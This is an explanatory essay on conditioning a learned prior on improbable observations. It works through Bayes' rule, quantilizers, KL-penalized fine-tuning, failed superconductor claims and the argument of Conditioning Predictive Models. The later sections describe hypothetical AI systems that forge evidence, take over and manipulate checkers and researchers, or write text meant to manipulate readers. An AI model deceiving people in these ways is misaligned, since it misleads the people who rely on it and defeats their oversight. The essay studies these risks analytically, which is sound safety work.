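# Conditioning a learned prior on improbable outcomes and the explanations it favors

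## What it means to condition a learned prior

Conditioning a probability distribution means updating it to account for an observation. A trained AI system has learned such a distribution from its training data, and users condition it whenever they supply a document, a measurement or a hypothetical and ask what follows.

Suppose a physicist gives a system a file of laboratory measurements and replication reports indicating that a material superconducts at room temperature, that is, carries current without resistance and without cooling. She asks what explains the file. The explanation could be a real discovery, a measurement error shared by several laboratories, a fraud, or an AI that wrote the whole file to mislead its readers. A real discovery is very unlikely at the outset, as is an AI forgery. Each further replication report makes honest error less credible but does little to rule out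 forgery, since a forger can write replication reports too. Evidence that looks stronger to the physicist may therefore move probability toward deception hypotheses, in which people or an AI produced the observation to mislead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises this worry about a document appearing today that completely solves AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. A model might infer from it that a malign superintelligence had tricked everyone involved. The paper also allows for a milder outcome, in which the model infers a world where alignment research is further along.

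### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before some observation comes in. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to that observation, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the observation is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the observation, and the bar means "given". The right side is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the observation, which is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis considered. That sum is the same for every hypothesis, so only the product of likelihood and prior determines which of two hypotheses is more probable given the observation. A hypothesis that fits the data perfectly can therefore still be less probable than another if its prior is low enough. A rare condition is an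 observation that all the ordinary hypotheses make very improbable.

"Prior" and "posterior" are relative to the data being considered. The distribution a system has after training is a posterior with respect to its training data, and it serves as the prior for the next thing a user shows it. "Learned prior" refers to the distribution in that second role.

Inferring a cause from an observation is usually much harder than predicting an observation from a cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it rains. Working out how probable rain is when the grass is wet requires adding up the alternatives, including snow, sleet and a sprinkler, and in realistic problems the number of alternatives grows exponentially. Real systems can therefore only approximate this calculation.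 A hypothesis missing from the sum also receives no probability, even if it would have fitted the observation well.

### Documents, world states and theories

A language model's prior, taken at face value, is a distribution over documents. Pre-training gives the model a probability for each string of text. Conditioning on the physicist's file then gives probabilities for the text that comes next, perhaps a discussion section, a sceptical review or a retraction notice, but not for the properties of the material itself.

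World states are the facts behind the text, such as whether the sample's resistance really falls to zero and whether the replicating laboratories exist. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable language model must also have a distribution over these, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings that a model of the author alone would predict badly. They expect the model to represent the author's immediate environment in some detail and remote parts of the world only roughly. This is a hypothesis about trained networks, and they list several alternatives, including that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics. Training on documents cannot fully determine which distribution over world states a model learns, because two distributions that give every document the same probability score equally well in pre-training, even if one contains mostly honest laboratories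 and the other a fair number of skilled forgers.

A theory is more general still. It states the mechanisms that produce world states and, through them, documents. In the 2025 design of Bengio and colleagues, a theory's prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it in a chosen language. If each bit halves the prior, ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. This theory prior formalizes the old preference for simple explanations, although their account leaves the choice of language open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the design, whose prior covers causal models together with the truth values of a vast set of statements. Causal models are programs that specify how each variable depends on its causes. The paper requires every admissible causal model to start with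 a probability above zero, so a theory that involves an elaborate hoax may start very low but not at zero.

### Observation conditionals

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, gives the standard example of what a user can and cannot tell a model. A vault holds a diamond, a camera watches the vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and places a screen in front of the lens, the camera may still show a diamond. If it does, a perfect predictor of the camera gives the same output as it would if the diamond were still there.

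Hubinger and colleagues apply the picture to what they call observation conditionals, which are conditions on things a camera could record. A user can give the model an image of a diamond in a vault and ask what the camera shows next, but can't condition it directly on the diamond being there, because the model accepts only observations as input. The model must infer which hidden states of the world would most probably have produced the image, then use those states to predict the next one. The intact vault is one such state and the screen is another, and their posterior probabilities depend on their priors. Hubinger and colleagues offer this network of hidden states as a way of thinking about a predictor's behaviour, and treat what the predictor actually computes as a separate question.

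For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turned the world into training data, in which people wrote things, websites published them, and developers scraped and filtered the result. A prompt then amounts to supposing that this text came through that procedure. Adding provenance, such as a web address or a date, helps to identify the source, but it is itself an observation that somebody could have faked or mislabelled. If the physicist adds signed statements from every replicating team to her file, those statements are also observations.

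The result of the backward step depends on what the prior already contains. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that receives the observation that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area can't use that explanation, and might infer an earthquake instead. The better-informed model reaches the more dramatic explanation because its knowledge has ruled out the mundane one. This suggests that greater accuracy alone will not solve the superconductor problem.

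### Ways to impose a condition

People impose conditions on a trained system in several ways. They write a prompt, which conditions the model on having observed that text. They draw many samples and discard those that fail some test, which leaves the original distribution restricted to the outputs that pass. They fine-tune the model toward outputs that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original distribution. In a Scientist AI, they put the condition into the context of a query, next to the statement whose probability they want.

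Hubinger and colleagues gave the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, and it produced text that began by saying no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model produced the opening of a paper that promised a full solution. Naming a source had changed which kind of document was likely. As they point out, the second output is a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and it does not show whether the model could have done better. Two samples from one fine-tuned model are only an illustration.

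Fine-tuning looks least like conditioning, and here there is a mathematical result. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning on reward alone makes a language model collapse into a degenerate distribution. The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. They show that training with this penalty approximates a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), gives the target distribution as

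π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives to text x, r(x) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential term does the work of the likelihood.

To illustrate the effect of β, suppose reviewers give reward 1 to any text that convinces them and 0 to the rest, and the original model writes a convincing text once in 10,000 samples. With β = 1, convincing texts still make up less than 0.03% of the target distribution. With β = 0.1 they make up about 69%, and as β approaches zero their share approaches 100%, the same as with filtering.

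Under the formula, two texts with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the original model. If the reviewers cannot tell a sound superconductivity paper from a good forgery, both become more likely by the same factor. Fine-tuning of this kind can therefore make convincing papers common without raising the proportion of them that are sound. It is less certain how closely real training follows the formula. Hubinger and colleagues note that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice, compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from the original.

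### Predictive models and the Scientist AI

A predictive model outputs what would probably be observed next, and the usual example is a pre-trained language model. The user gets a likely document, sampled from the model's distribution given the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues assume that each output is the model's best available prediction, so it never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. They would condition the model on situations in which people write something valuable, such as good AI safety research, and then read the predicted text. Given the physicist's file as its prompt, such a model would return the sort of explanation that someone would probably write after a file like that.

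The Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero are developing, returns probabilities. The 2025 version has a world model that proposes causal theories and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 version, a Predictor estimates how probable a statement y is given a context x. It can do this directly or by averaging over hidden causes, which a second part, the Explainer, proposes and the Predictor scores. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", which the paper calls contextualization, and a guardrail withholds an answer when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The physicist would receive a probability that the material superconducts at room temperature, and could also see the proposed causes behind that number. The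 training target is the posterior given a fixed dataset, and this posterior acts as the learned prior for her query.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing among options, as an alternative to maximizing expected utility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), explains the motive. If a utility function leaves out something people care about, the highest-scoring option may be a strange and harmful shortcut. For example, a system told only to make money on the stock market might crash the market. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over options, ranks the options by expected utility, and samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes more like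 a maximizer that can choose only among options the base distribution contains.

In MIRI's example, the base distribution consists of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Suppose the task is to cure cancer, and a careless objective gives a high score to lowering cancer rates by spreading another terminal illness. People hardly ever do this, so the quantilizer is unlikely to do it either. The protection comes entirely from the base distribution, since the ranking alone would put that plan near the top. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) states the assumption that the losses the objective overlooks must be small on average under the base distribution. He accepts it because a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes he often makes himself. Taylor's own analysis found that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions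 tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey's reason is fair for human demonstrations but much weaker when the base distribution is a learned prior and the score rewards something rare. Apart from ties, sampling from the top fraction q is the same as conditioning the base distribution on an option scoring in that fraction. If the base is a language model and the score measures how convincing a superconductivity file looks, the best 1% of files contains whatever mixture of real and forged ones the model's prior puts there, and choosing among them at random does not remove the forgeries.

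## How a rare condition promotes an unlikely explanation

Conditioning can raise the probability of an unlikely explanation only so far, and the limit depends on how improbable the condition was. Let D be a deception hypothesis and E the observation that a user supplies. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(D) gives the factor by which the observation multiplies the probability of deception:

P(D | E) / P(D) = P(E | D) / P(E) ≤ 1 / P(E)

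Conditioning on E can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most 1/P(E), because no likelihood can exceed one. This bound, the amplification ceiling, applies to every hypothesis, and a hypothesis reaches it only if it makes the observation certain.

Suppose someone conditions a prior by drawing possible worlds from it and discarding them until one fits the observation. If one world in 10,000 fits, the search takes 10,000 draws on average. If one world in a million contains a deceptive AI that would stage the observation, those draws include an average of 0.01 such worlds, so the world she keeps has at most a 1% chance of being one of them. That limit falls to 0.01% if one world in 100 fits the observation, and rises to 100%, which rules nothing out, if only one in a million fits.

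P(E) is a sum over all the model's hypotheses, so a mundane explanation that makes the observation more common raises P(E) and lowers the maximum posterior probability of every exotic explanation. A user who misjudges P(E) will also misjudge that maximum.

### The quantilizer bound and the distance moved

Jessica Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers is the same inequality. According to MIRI, she shows that sampling from the best 10% of a base distribution has an expected cost at most 10 times that of sampling from the whole distribution, and that for the best 1% the factor is 100. The reason is that a quantilizer never makes any option more than 1/q times as probable as it was before. Conditioning on E multiplies the probability of each outcome compatible with E by exactly 1/P(E) and sets the rest to zero. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, this gives

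expected cost after conditioning ≤ expected cost under the prior / P(E)

This is Taylor's bound with q replaced by P(E). If the cost is 1 in worlds where D is true and 0 elsewhere, the expected cost is the probability of D, and the bound reduces to the amplification ceiling.

A designer chooses q, but P(E) depends on the model and the user's request, and the user may have no good estimate of it. Several mild conditions can also combine into a severe one. Ten successive conditions, each with probability one in ten given those before it, have a joint probability of one in ten billion. MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense, so another selection rule can't get more value from the same base distribution under the same guarantee. Doing better requires a better base distribution or some knowledge of where the costs lie.

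The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the penalty in fine-tuning measures, is the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities have changed. For an old distribution P and a new one Q it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

After conditioning, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) equals 1/P(E) for every outcome that remains, so the divergence is log 1/P(E). No other distribution that keeps only outcomes compatible with E is closer to the prior. In base 2, a one-in-a-million condition gives a divergence of about 20 bits. Simplicity penalties on theories are also measured in bits, so such a condition can in principle offset a penalty of about 20 bits.

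### The superconductor file in numbers

The table shows the arithmetic for the physicist's file of measurements and replication reports. All the priors and likelihoods are invented. E is the event that a file arrives reporting room-temperature superconductivity with consistent results from several laboratories. The last column changes only the likelihood under human fraud, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the file | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior with likelier fraud |
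|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine discovery | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 33% | 21% |
| Honest error | 0.05 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Human fraud | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 7% | 42% |
| AI-staged evidence | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 60% | 37% |
| Everything else | about 0.949 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With the original numbers, P(E) is the sum of the fourth column, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the ceiling on any explanation's increase in probability is a factor of about 660,000. The probability of AI staging rises by a factor of nearly 600,000 because AI staging makes the file almost certain. The probability of a genuine discovery rises by a factor of about 330,000, and human fraud becomes 66 times as probable. Honest error, which was initially 50,000 times as probable as AI staging, falls to a fifteenth of its prior probability.

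The whole distribution moves by about 19.3 bits. About 18 of those bits come from the change in which explanation is probable. The rest come from changes within each explanation, such as a shift toward the rare frauds that involve an unusual number of accomplices.

The ranking is fragile because a tenfold change in one likelihood puts human fraud ahead of AI staging, and nobody can estimate the probability of a multi-laboratory fraud to within a factor of ten. Raising the likelihood under AI staging from 0.9 to 1 would change almost nothing. The prior probability of AI staging matters far more, and the argument that predictive models will infer a deceptive AI depends on it. In this example, a discovery and an AI forgery with equal priors end up within a factor of two of each other in probability.

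### Two superconductor claims that failed

Two recent cases suggest how much the likelihoods for error and fraud depend on what counts as a replication. In July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They reported a sharp drop in resistance and showed a sample partly levitating over a magnet. By mid-August, as Dan Garisto reported in *Nature*, other laboratories had traced the drop to copper sulfide, an impurity that changes structure at about the temperature where the drop occurred. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators.

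This was an honest error, and replication attempts exposed it within weeks, which is a reason to think error is unlikely to produce a whole file of successes. But the recipe produced the copper sulfide, so laboratories that followed it closely could make the same impurity and see some of the same effects. Their mistakes were therefore not independent. If such dependence raised the likelihood under honest error from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, and the rest of the original table stayed the same, the posterior would be 77% for honest error and 14% for AI staging.

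Ranga Dias, then at the University of Rochester, reported in *Nature* in March 2023 that a nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride superconducts at about 21 °C under roughly 10,000 atmospheres. The journal had already retracted an earlier claim of room-temperature superconductivity from his group, and it retracted this one in November 2023 after eight of his co-authors asked it to. Outside scientists investigated 16 allegations against Dias for the university and concluded in every case that misconduct was more likely than not, including the fabrication and falsification of data. *Nature*'s news team published their findings in April 2024.

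Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the lutetium result failed. Russell Hemley's group at the University of Illinois Chicago posted measurements that supported it, but the sample came from Dias's laboratory. A reader who counts such a measurement as a fully independent replication will give fraud too low a likelihood. The table's 10⁻⁴ is reasonable if every laboratory made its own sample, since each would then have had to join the fraud, but it is too low if one laboratory supplied samples to the others.

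Both cases favour mundane explanations, since they show that error and fraud do produce superconductivity claims. But they can't settle the whole table, because neither provides a frequency for AI-staged evidence or an example of a file in which many independent laboratories agreed.

### Two senses of "improbable"

Any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable. If a model gives each word in a 5,000-word file, on average, a one in ten chance of following the words before it, the exact text has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. An ordinary file of the same length about soil samples is about as improbable. If a tiny probability were enough to promote deception hypotheses, every long prompt would promote them.

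An essay on coin flips, *The Ghost of Statistics Past*, explains why this does not happen. For a fair coin, 20 heads in a row and a particular irregular sequence of 20 flips with 12 heads are equally improbable, at less than one in a million. Only the run of heads makes people suspicious, because they know that trick coins exist and that some would produce it. No coin makes the irregular sequence likely. Even the best-fitting coin, with a 60% chance of heads, makes it less than twice as probable as a fair coin does.

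The essay illustrates this with 11 possible coins, which have equal priors and chances of heads from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The probability that the coin is fair drops from one in 11 to less than one in a million after 20 heads, but rises to more than one in four after the irregular sequence.

An observation can be far less probable than another and still change the ranking much less. Averaged over the 11 coins, 20 heads has a probability of about 10%, so the ceiling is 9.7. The coin that always lands heads reaches it, going from 9% to 88%. The irregular sequence has an average probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ and a ceiling of nearly three million, yet no coin's probability rises by more than a factor of about four. A small P(E) permits a large promotion, but one occurs only if some hypothesis gives the observation a much higher probability than its rivals do.

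For the superconductor file, the likelihoods in the table are the probabilities of receiving a file of this kind under each explanation. Including the exact wording multiplies each likelihood by an extra, tiny factor, which cancels if it is about the same for every explanation. The text's improbability under the model is therefore the wrong thing to measure. The extra factor does not cancel when the wording itself is informative, as when two supposedly independent laboratories report identical noise in their data.

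The same distinction applies to "AI-staged evidence". An AI able to forge any document might forge a cancer trial, a bank statement or nothing at all, so its existence alone does not make a superconductivity file 90% likely. The likelihood of 0.9 applies only to the narrower hypothesis that an AI has set out to stage this kind of file for this reader, and the prior of 10⁻⁶ has to include the improbability of that choice. If the model gives a probability of one in 1,000 that an AI capable of staging the file exists, and one in 1,000 that such an AI would choose to do so, the product is the prior of 10⁻⁶. Combining the broad prior of one in 1,000 with the narrow likelihood of 0.9 would overstate the joint probability of the hypothesis and the file a thousandfold.

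### The telepathy experiment

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a well-known example of how strong evidence can make deception a plausible explanation again. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), concerns a report that Gloria Stewart correctly guessed 9,410 cards in 37,100 trials. Random guessing would average one correct card in five, or about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Her score was 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

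Jaynes first compares chance with the hypothesis that she was telepathic to exactly the degree needed for her success rate of 25.36%. This hypothesis gives her exact score a probability of only about 0.5%, since many nearby scores were almost as likely. Chance gives it a probability more than 10¹³⁰ times smaller. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, almost any prior for telepathy, including Jaynes's own of one in ten billion, would leave it practically certain.

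The calculation leaves out the other ways such a report could arise. Jaynes lists record-keeping errors, a small mirror the experimenters failed to notice, selective reporting of good days, and fabrication. He calls all of these "deception", even the innocent ones, which is a broader use of the word than in this report. He thinks perhaps 100 such hypotheses are worth considering, and judges each more probable beforehand than telepathy. If they account for the score as well as telepathy does, their posterior odds against telepathy equal their prior odds.

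Suppose each of the 100 deception hypotheses has a prior of one in a million, a figure that is not Jaynes's. Together they have a prior of one in 10,000, compared with one in ten billion for telepathy. After conditioning on the report, chance has a negligible probability, deception has nearly all of it, and telepathy has about one in a million. The probability of telepathy has risen by a factor of 10,000 but is still very low. It could not have risen more, because the deception hypotheses give the report a probability of about one in 10,000, which sets the ceiling at that factor.

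Jaynes concludes that sensational data offered as evidence for telepathy are counterproductive, because they lead the reader to believe in deception. Most of the probability does go to deception, but in the calculation above the probability of telepathy never falls. It would fall only if deception predicted the additional data better than telepathy does.

Jaynes focuses on the report because readers of a journal never saw the cards. Like a model that receives an observation conditional, they have only the report, however many successes it describes. Further evidence about these experiments later supported the deception hypothesis. But well-founded suspicion can be mistaken. Jaynes recounts that in Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until a fall of meteorites at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study.

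Jaynes had a similar experience when he and G. L. Bretthorst reported a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. At first others did not believe them. He thinks people would have immediately accepted a claimed improvement of 50%. The two eventually persuaded people by giving away their programs, so that doubters could run them on data they chose themselves. A true claim would pass that test and an exaggerated one would probably fail it, so passing it was much stronger evidence against deception than another table of their own impressive results would have been.

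### When agreement lowers confidence

Confidence in a true hypothesis can fall as supporting evidence accumulates. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick a suspect from a line of people. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes a 1% chance that the parade is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt.

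Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications and falls to about 52% after 13. In an unbiased parade, 13 witnesses would very rarely all identify the suspect, even a guilty one, because each witness misses a guilty suspect nearly half the time. Unanimity is much more likely in a biased parade, where identifications carry no information about guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

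A fault that was unlikely beforehand can therefore become the most likely explanation if it predicts perfect agreement better than the truth does. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the exact curve depends on simplifying assumptions. In their model, a parade is either fair or strongly biased, and bias affects every witness alike. Real parades can be slightly biased, or biased for only some witnesses.

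The same effect appears if the physicist receives more replication reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new report is positive with probability 0.8 if the discovery is genuine, since competent laboratories sometimes fail, and with probability 0.95 if an AI is writing the reports. Assuming that fraud and error explain none of the new reports, ten more positive ones would raise the probability of AI staging from 60% to about 91% and lower that of a genuine discovery from 33% to about 9%. The genuine discovery becomes less probable because a real superconductor would usually have produced one or two failed replications.

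Gunn and colleagues describe a rule in ancient Jewish law that takes account of this. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues show that requiring at least one dissent could substantially reduce false convictions, and they recommend upper as well as lower thresholds where a systematic failure would produce consistent results. An upper threshold would catch a careless forger, but not one who knows how often real laboratories fail and includes the right number of failures. If the forged reports matched real ones in every such respect, their likelihood ratio would be one, and more reports would not change the odds of discovery versus forgery.

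Their example from cryptography shows how repetition runs into a floor. Some encryption systems need large prime numbers, and a common test accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. If each repetition is independent, k repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a composite to 4⁻ᵏ, so 64 of them should bring it down to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number. If p is the probability of such a fault, the chance of a false acceptance is

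4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

and no number of repetitions brings this below p. Gunn and colleagues estimate p at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for ordinary memory after a month of running, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended failure rate. Error-correcting memory reduces p itself, and they calculate that it can bring the failure rate close to the intended level.

For the superconductor file, p is the probability of a forgery that would pass every check the physicist can describe to the model. Another check can reduce the remaining doubt only if a genuine discovery is more likely than a forgery to pass it.

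## The case that predictive models will infer a deceptive AI

The superconductor table gave AI-staged evidence a prior of one in a million, an invented number that some readers will find far too high. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that an AI explanation can become the most probable one even if its prior is low, because people would use a powerful predictive model mainly to get better work than they could produce without it. The further a request goes beyond what human authors would probably write, the less likely a human author becomes. A model that infers an AI author will then predict what that AI would write.

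### The argument step by step

Hubinger and colleagues do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The requests most worth making are for outputs that people are unlikely to produce by default.
2. The model gives some probability to a malign superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that works against their interests. It may exist already, or come to exist by the date of the text the model predicts.
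3. Such an AI could stage whatever observation a user conditions on.
4. So if the observation is improbable enough in worlds without the AI, the AI becomes its leading explanation.
5. A model that infers such an AI outputs its best guess at what the AI would write, which may be text designed to manipulate the reader.

Their chess example shows how an AI can become the most likely author of what a model is given. Suppose a model receives the record of an exceptionally strong game. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that exceptional human players had played it. By 2022, if the game was strong enough, it had almost certainly come from an AI, because machines had become better at chess than people.

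The chess example shows only how a model could infer an AI author, since a chess engine doesn't deceive anyone. The example of a full alignment solution dated one year from now adds the danger that a deceptive AI might have written it to manipulate whoever is querying the model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it is also very improbable that people would solve the whole problem within a year, in reply to readers who find the deceptive AI far-fetched. The model therefore has to compare the probabilities of two unlikely histories.

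The worry appeared earlier in two posts by Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) he proposed a prompt about Alice, an alignment researcher who has solved 47 open problems. Three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. He pointed out that Alice could be an AI that had taken over the world and manipulated the programs and the researchers.

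Jermyn's follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), describes two ways to end up predicting a deceptive AI. A user can ask about a distant future, which has a decent chance of containing one, or can impose a condition so unlikely that an AI becomes a good explanation for it. Combining short predictions does not avoid the problem. If a user asks for the next five years of alignment research, conditions the model on all of it existing today, and then asks for five more years, Jermyn thinks the sudden appearance of that research "almost guarantees" that a powerful AI is involved. Hubinger and colleagues add that the improbability can't compound forever, since the model will eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself produced the research, though it might not predict that the other model is aligned.

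### The threshold

Let m be the baseline probability, s the chance that the AI stages the observation E if it exists, and "no such AI" the set of worlds without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the small chance that people produce E unaided in a world that also contains the AI. The AI's prior times likelihood is then m·s, and the total for everything else is (1 − m)·P(E | no such AI). The AI is more probable than all other explanations combined when

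P(E | no such AI) < m·s / (1 − m)

For small m, the right side is close to m·s.

Hubinger and colleagues put the rule a little differently. They warn against conditioning on observations "with probability less than the baseline probability" that a malign superintelligence already exists. A footnote explains that they take s to be roughly one and that the limit falls if s is smaller. If "probability" here meant P(E), the rule would never apply, because P(E) includes the AI's own contribution:

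P(E) = m·s + (1 − m)·P(E | no such AI) ≥ m·s

With s = 1, no observation can be less probable than m, so the rule makes sense only if it refers to the probability of E in worlds without the AI. James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger had already given that version in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), where they divide the odds of a manipulative AI by the probability of the condition given that there is no such AI.

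The table shows what happens with a baseline probability of one in 1,000, again an invented figure.

| Probability of E without the AI | Overall P(E), s = 1 | Posterior of the AI, s = 1 | Posterior of the AI, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 99.9% | 91% |

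The distinction matters in practice because a cautious user might ask the model for P(E) and go ahead only if the answer is not too small. Between the last two rows, the event becomes 100 times harder for people to bring about, yet P(E) barely changes. The AI is the more likely explanation when P(E) is below 2·m·s, and P(E) never falls below m·s, so the dangerous values all lie within a factor of two. The user would need the probability of E given no such AI, but she can't condition directly on the absence of one.

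The threshold also doesn't separate safe requests from unsafe ones, because a language model samples from its distribution. With a posterior of 1%, about one output in 100 is a prediction of the AI's text, and the chance of getting at least one in 100 independent samples is about 63%.

### Mundane explanations for impressive results

The claim that useful requests are improbable needs some care, because it is easy to write a text that announces a solution to alignment without having one. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a good title for a real textbook and, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, for an April Fools' Day post. The model may also infer that somebody wrote the text as a prompt to extract a prediction. A reader commenting on Jermyn's first post raised honest error as another possibility. A company may be thought to have solved alignment when it has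 made a mistake that nobody has noticed.

Each of these possibilities raises P(E | no such AI). If one of them is the leading explanation, the model will probably output a parody, a longer prompt or a mistaken paper. That isn't what the user wanted, but it doesn't come from a superintelligence trying to manipulate her.

Users will want to rule out these explanations, but doing so can make a deceptive AI more probable. To exclude fiction, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on more observations: the textbook stays online for several days, it does not appear on 1 April, other sources publish detailed technical analyses of it, and alignment researchers release cryptographically signed testimonials. Like extra replication reports for a superconductor, these observations do little to rule out an AI forgery. Suppose people would produce the announcement alone with probability one in 100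 and the full set of observations with probability one in a million, while s stays at 0.01 because an AI that staged the announcement would stage the rest too. The AI's posterior probability then rises from 0.1% to 91%, as the table's last column shows.

A more serious objection comes from the paper's own milder reading, in which the model infers a world where alignment research is further along. According to the paper, this could limit how improbable the scenario is, and so how weird the predictions get. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the field is years ahead of what its training data show, and a 1 in 100 chance that a solution appears this year if so. That contributes 10⁻⁵ to P(E | no such AI), however poor the other human explanations are. In the table's last column, m·s is also 10⁻⁵, so the advanced field would be about as probable an explanation as the AI.

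How reassuring this is depends on the model's training data. A model trained on most published alignment research can estimate well how far the field has got, which makes a hidden lead of several years less plausible. The conditions that allow a hidden lead also make a hidden AI more plausible, since a laboratory that could conceal years of research might be able to conceal what it built. Still, the argument doesn't show that the AI must be a more probable explanation than the advanced field. That depends on the small probability the model assigns to each, and Hubinger and colleagues say only that the milder reading is possible.

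### The baseline probability

A well-informed model would almost certainly give some probability to a malign superintelligence, even if its training data contained no example of one. But that probability, m, could be very small. If m were one in a trillion, the AI would be the most likely explanation only when the requested outcome was far less probable than what most people would ask for.

Hubinger and colleagues expect m to be much larger. They think it could be "quite high" by the time anyone has built a predictive model this powerful, and say that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing is enough to raise it. This is a forecast about a future model's beliefs, so it doesn't establish how large m is for any particular system. The forecast is plausible for the models they have in mind, since a world able to build a very powerful predictor could probably build other powerful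 AIs.

The inference depends on the probability the model assigns to the condition, which can differ from the user's estimate. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a user who conditions on a nuclear war to get a world in which AI progress has slowed. The user thinks such a war is fairly likely, but the model has learned a sophisticated theory of international politics and assigns war an extremely low probability. The model may then rate manipulation by an AI as a better explanation for the reports of war than an actual war.

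Asking about a later year gives people longer to solve alignment, but it also gives somebody more time to build a malign AI. Asking about next month makes both a human solution and a new malign AI less likely. A malign AI may also already exist when the prediction starts, and choosing a nearer date doesn't reduce that risk.

Another objection is that a superintelligence that wanted to help people could also write a full alignment solution, and its solution would be genuine. If the model gave equal prior probabilities to helpful and malign superintelligences, and each was equally likely to produce E, the malign one could never get more than half the posterior. This objection is strong for chess games or superconductors but weaker for an alignment solution, because the request presupposes that people do not yet know how to make a superintelligence helpful. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning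 on worlds where aligned AIs are more likely, but they expect this to require a really good idea of how to align powerful AI systems, which they do not think anyone has.

They also claim that the posterior probability of malign superintelligence "should always be higher than the prior". They conclude that models will predict malign superintelligences before any exist. As a general statement about conditioning, this is false. The probability of the AI rises only if

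P(E | malign AI) > P(E)

and some observations must lower it, since the posteriors, averaged over everything that might be observed, have to equal the prior. Suppose that a malign AI would publish a fake alignment solution this year with probability 0.5, and people would publish a convincing one with probability one in 10,000. If the year passes with no such publication, the probability of the AI falls by about half.

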